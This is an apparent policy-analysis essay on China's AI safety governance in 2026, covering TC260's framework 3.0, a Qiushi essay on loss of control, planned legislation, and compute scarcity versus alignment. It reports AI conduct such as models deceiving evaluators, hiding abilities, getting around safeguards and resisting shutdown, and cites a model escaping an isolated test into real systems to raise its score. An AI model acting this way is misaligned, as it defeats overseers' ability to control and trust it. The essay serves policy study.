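TC260 has issued a new edition of its framework every September since 2024. Version 2.0, in 2025, added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and described a possible future in which AI gains resources and competes with people for control. Version 3.0 came out on September 14, 2026, under the guidance of the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

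The new version treats loss of control as something that has already begun. TC260 lists "insufficient safety alignment" in training as a source of risk. It warns that models may get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. One of its examples is a model that broke out of an isolated test and into real outside systems to improve its score, which closely matches OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The preface also calls for vigilance about whether self-improving AI will develop faster than people can foresee or control. The published parts of America's June order on testing contain nothing so direct about misalignment.

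The opening principles of TC260's framework describe innovation and development as the "first priority", and the framework isn't law. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use it to judge companies. Companies therefore have some reason to follow it, but its principles and risk list don't specify how much alignment research would be enough.

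China may adopt binding rules later. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported. Outside experts have already drafted possible AI laws. Such standards could cover training as well as release, and so apply to models that a company uses only for its own research. The announcement doesn't show whether the standards will deal with hidden aims in AI systems or only with content, data and cyberattacks.

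The strongest official language appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, on November 16. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) wrote that frontier models "already show signs of breaking free from human constraints". The essay adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI may develop "goals inconsistent with human expectations" and could even create major risks "that threaten human survival". The journal repeated the passage on its website eleven days later, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which suggests the editors stood by it.

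jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase for an explosion to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The post quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. It also warns that the essay may express the journal's own view without signaling a change of policy.

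Qing Yuan's recommendations are much milder than the warning. The essay calls for research on "trustworthy AI", detecting risks, tracing software flaws and spotting deepfakes, and for sharing the results openly. International cooperation would begin with less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief. The essay does not call for slowing down or setting aside chips for alignment. One long sentence, which ends with keeping AI "always under human control", also appears almost word for word in TC260's framework. It probably comes from a common official text, perhaps President Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July, since both documents contain other phrases from that speech. The shared wording is better evidence of an agreed party line than either document would be alone, though an agreed line may still receive no funding.

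### Whether control or rivalry matters more

On one reading of this record, the party's concern with control, which extends to companies and newspapers as well as the army, favors alignment. The party can also give orders to private developers more easily than Washington can. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warn about. The growth in papers, Zhou's role in setting standards and the blunt wording of the framework fit this reading.

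If officials mainly fear that a chatbot will embarrass the party, a filter and a list of forbidden questions will satisfy them in the short run, with less work than technical safety research. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but gave it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to an earlier issue of *AI Safety in China*. The events of 2026 may have changed that ranking. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, leaves open whether Xi's speech will lead to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry.

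The other reading is that rivalry and a shortage of chips push alignment aside. When Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Competition between companies adds to the pressure. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to overtake him at his own specialty within a year. He wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too", since he sees no point in holding back when other companies would carry on.

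American export controls make chips scarce, and the effect on alignment depends on how a developer divides the loss. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 90 to stay competitive and 10 for alignment. If it loses eight units and spreads the loss evenly, alignment keeps 9.2 units, still 10% of the total. If managers take all eight units from alignment, it keeps two, or about 2% of what remains. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team suggests that managers often protect competitive work at alignment's expense even when they have far more chips.

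The compute shortage limits some kinds of safety research less than others. Theory, small-scale interpretability and tests of finished models need relatively few chips, and university researchers can study the internals of the open models that Chinese companies release. That may be why papers have multiplied despite the shortage. But researchers still need a developer's cooperation to experiment on the strongest models, where dangerous misalignment would first appear.

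The first reading looks roughly right for the state institutes, because their safety work has grown and officials seem to approve of it. Rivalry probably has more influence on the companies that do most of the frontier development, given how little they disclose and how firmly Beijing rejects a slowdown. Concordia reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, as one would expect if developers worked hardest on the faults that regulators and customers can see.

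The Chinese government could change AI companies' incentives faster than the US government could. Developers already have to show the regulator that a chatbot refuses forbidden questions before the public can use it. TC260 has now described models that deceive evaluators and resist shutdown, so officials could add tests for those behaviors to the same procedure. Companies would then have a commercial reason to study the behaviors, although some would just train their models to pass the tests.
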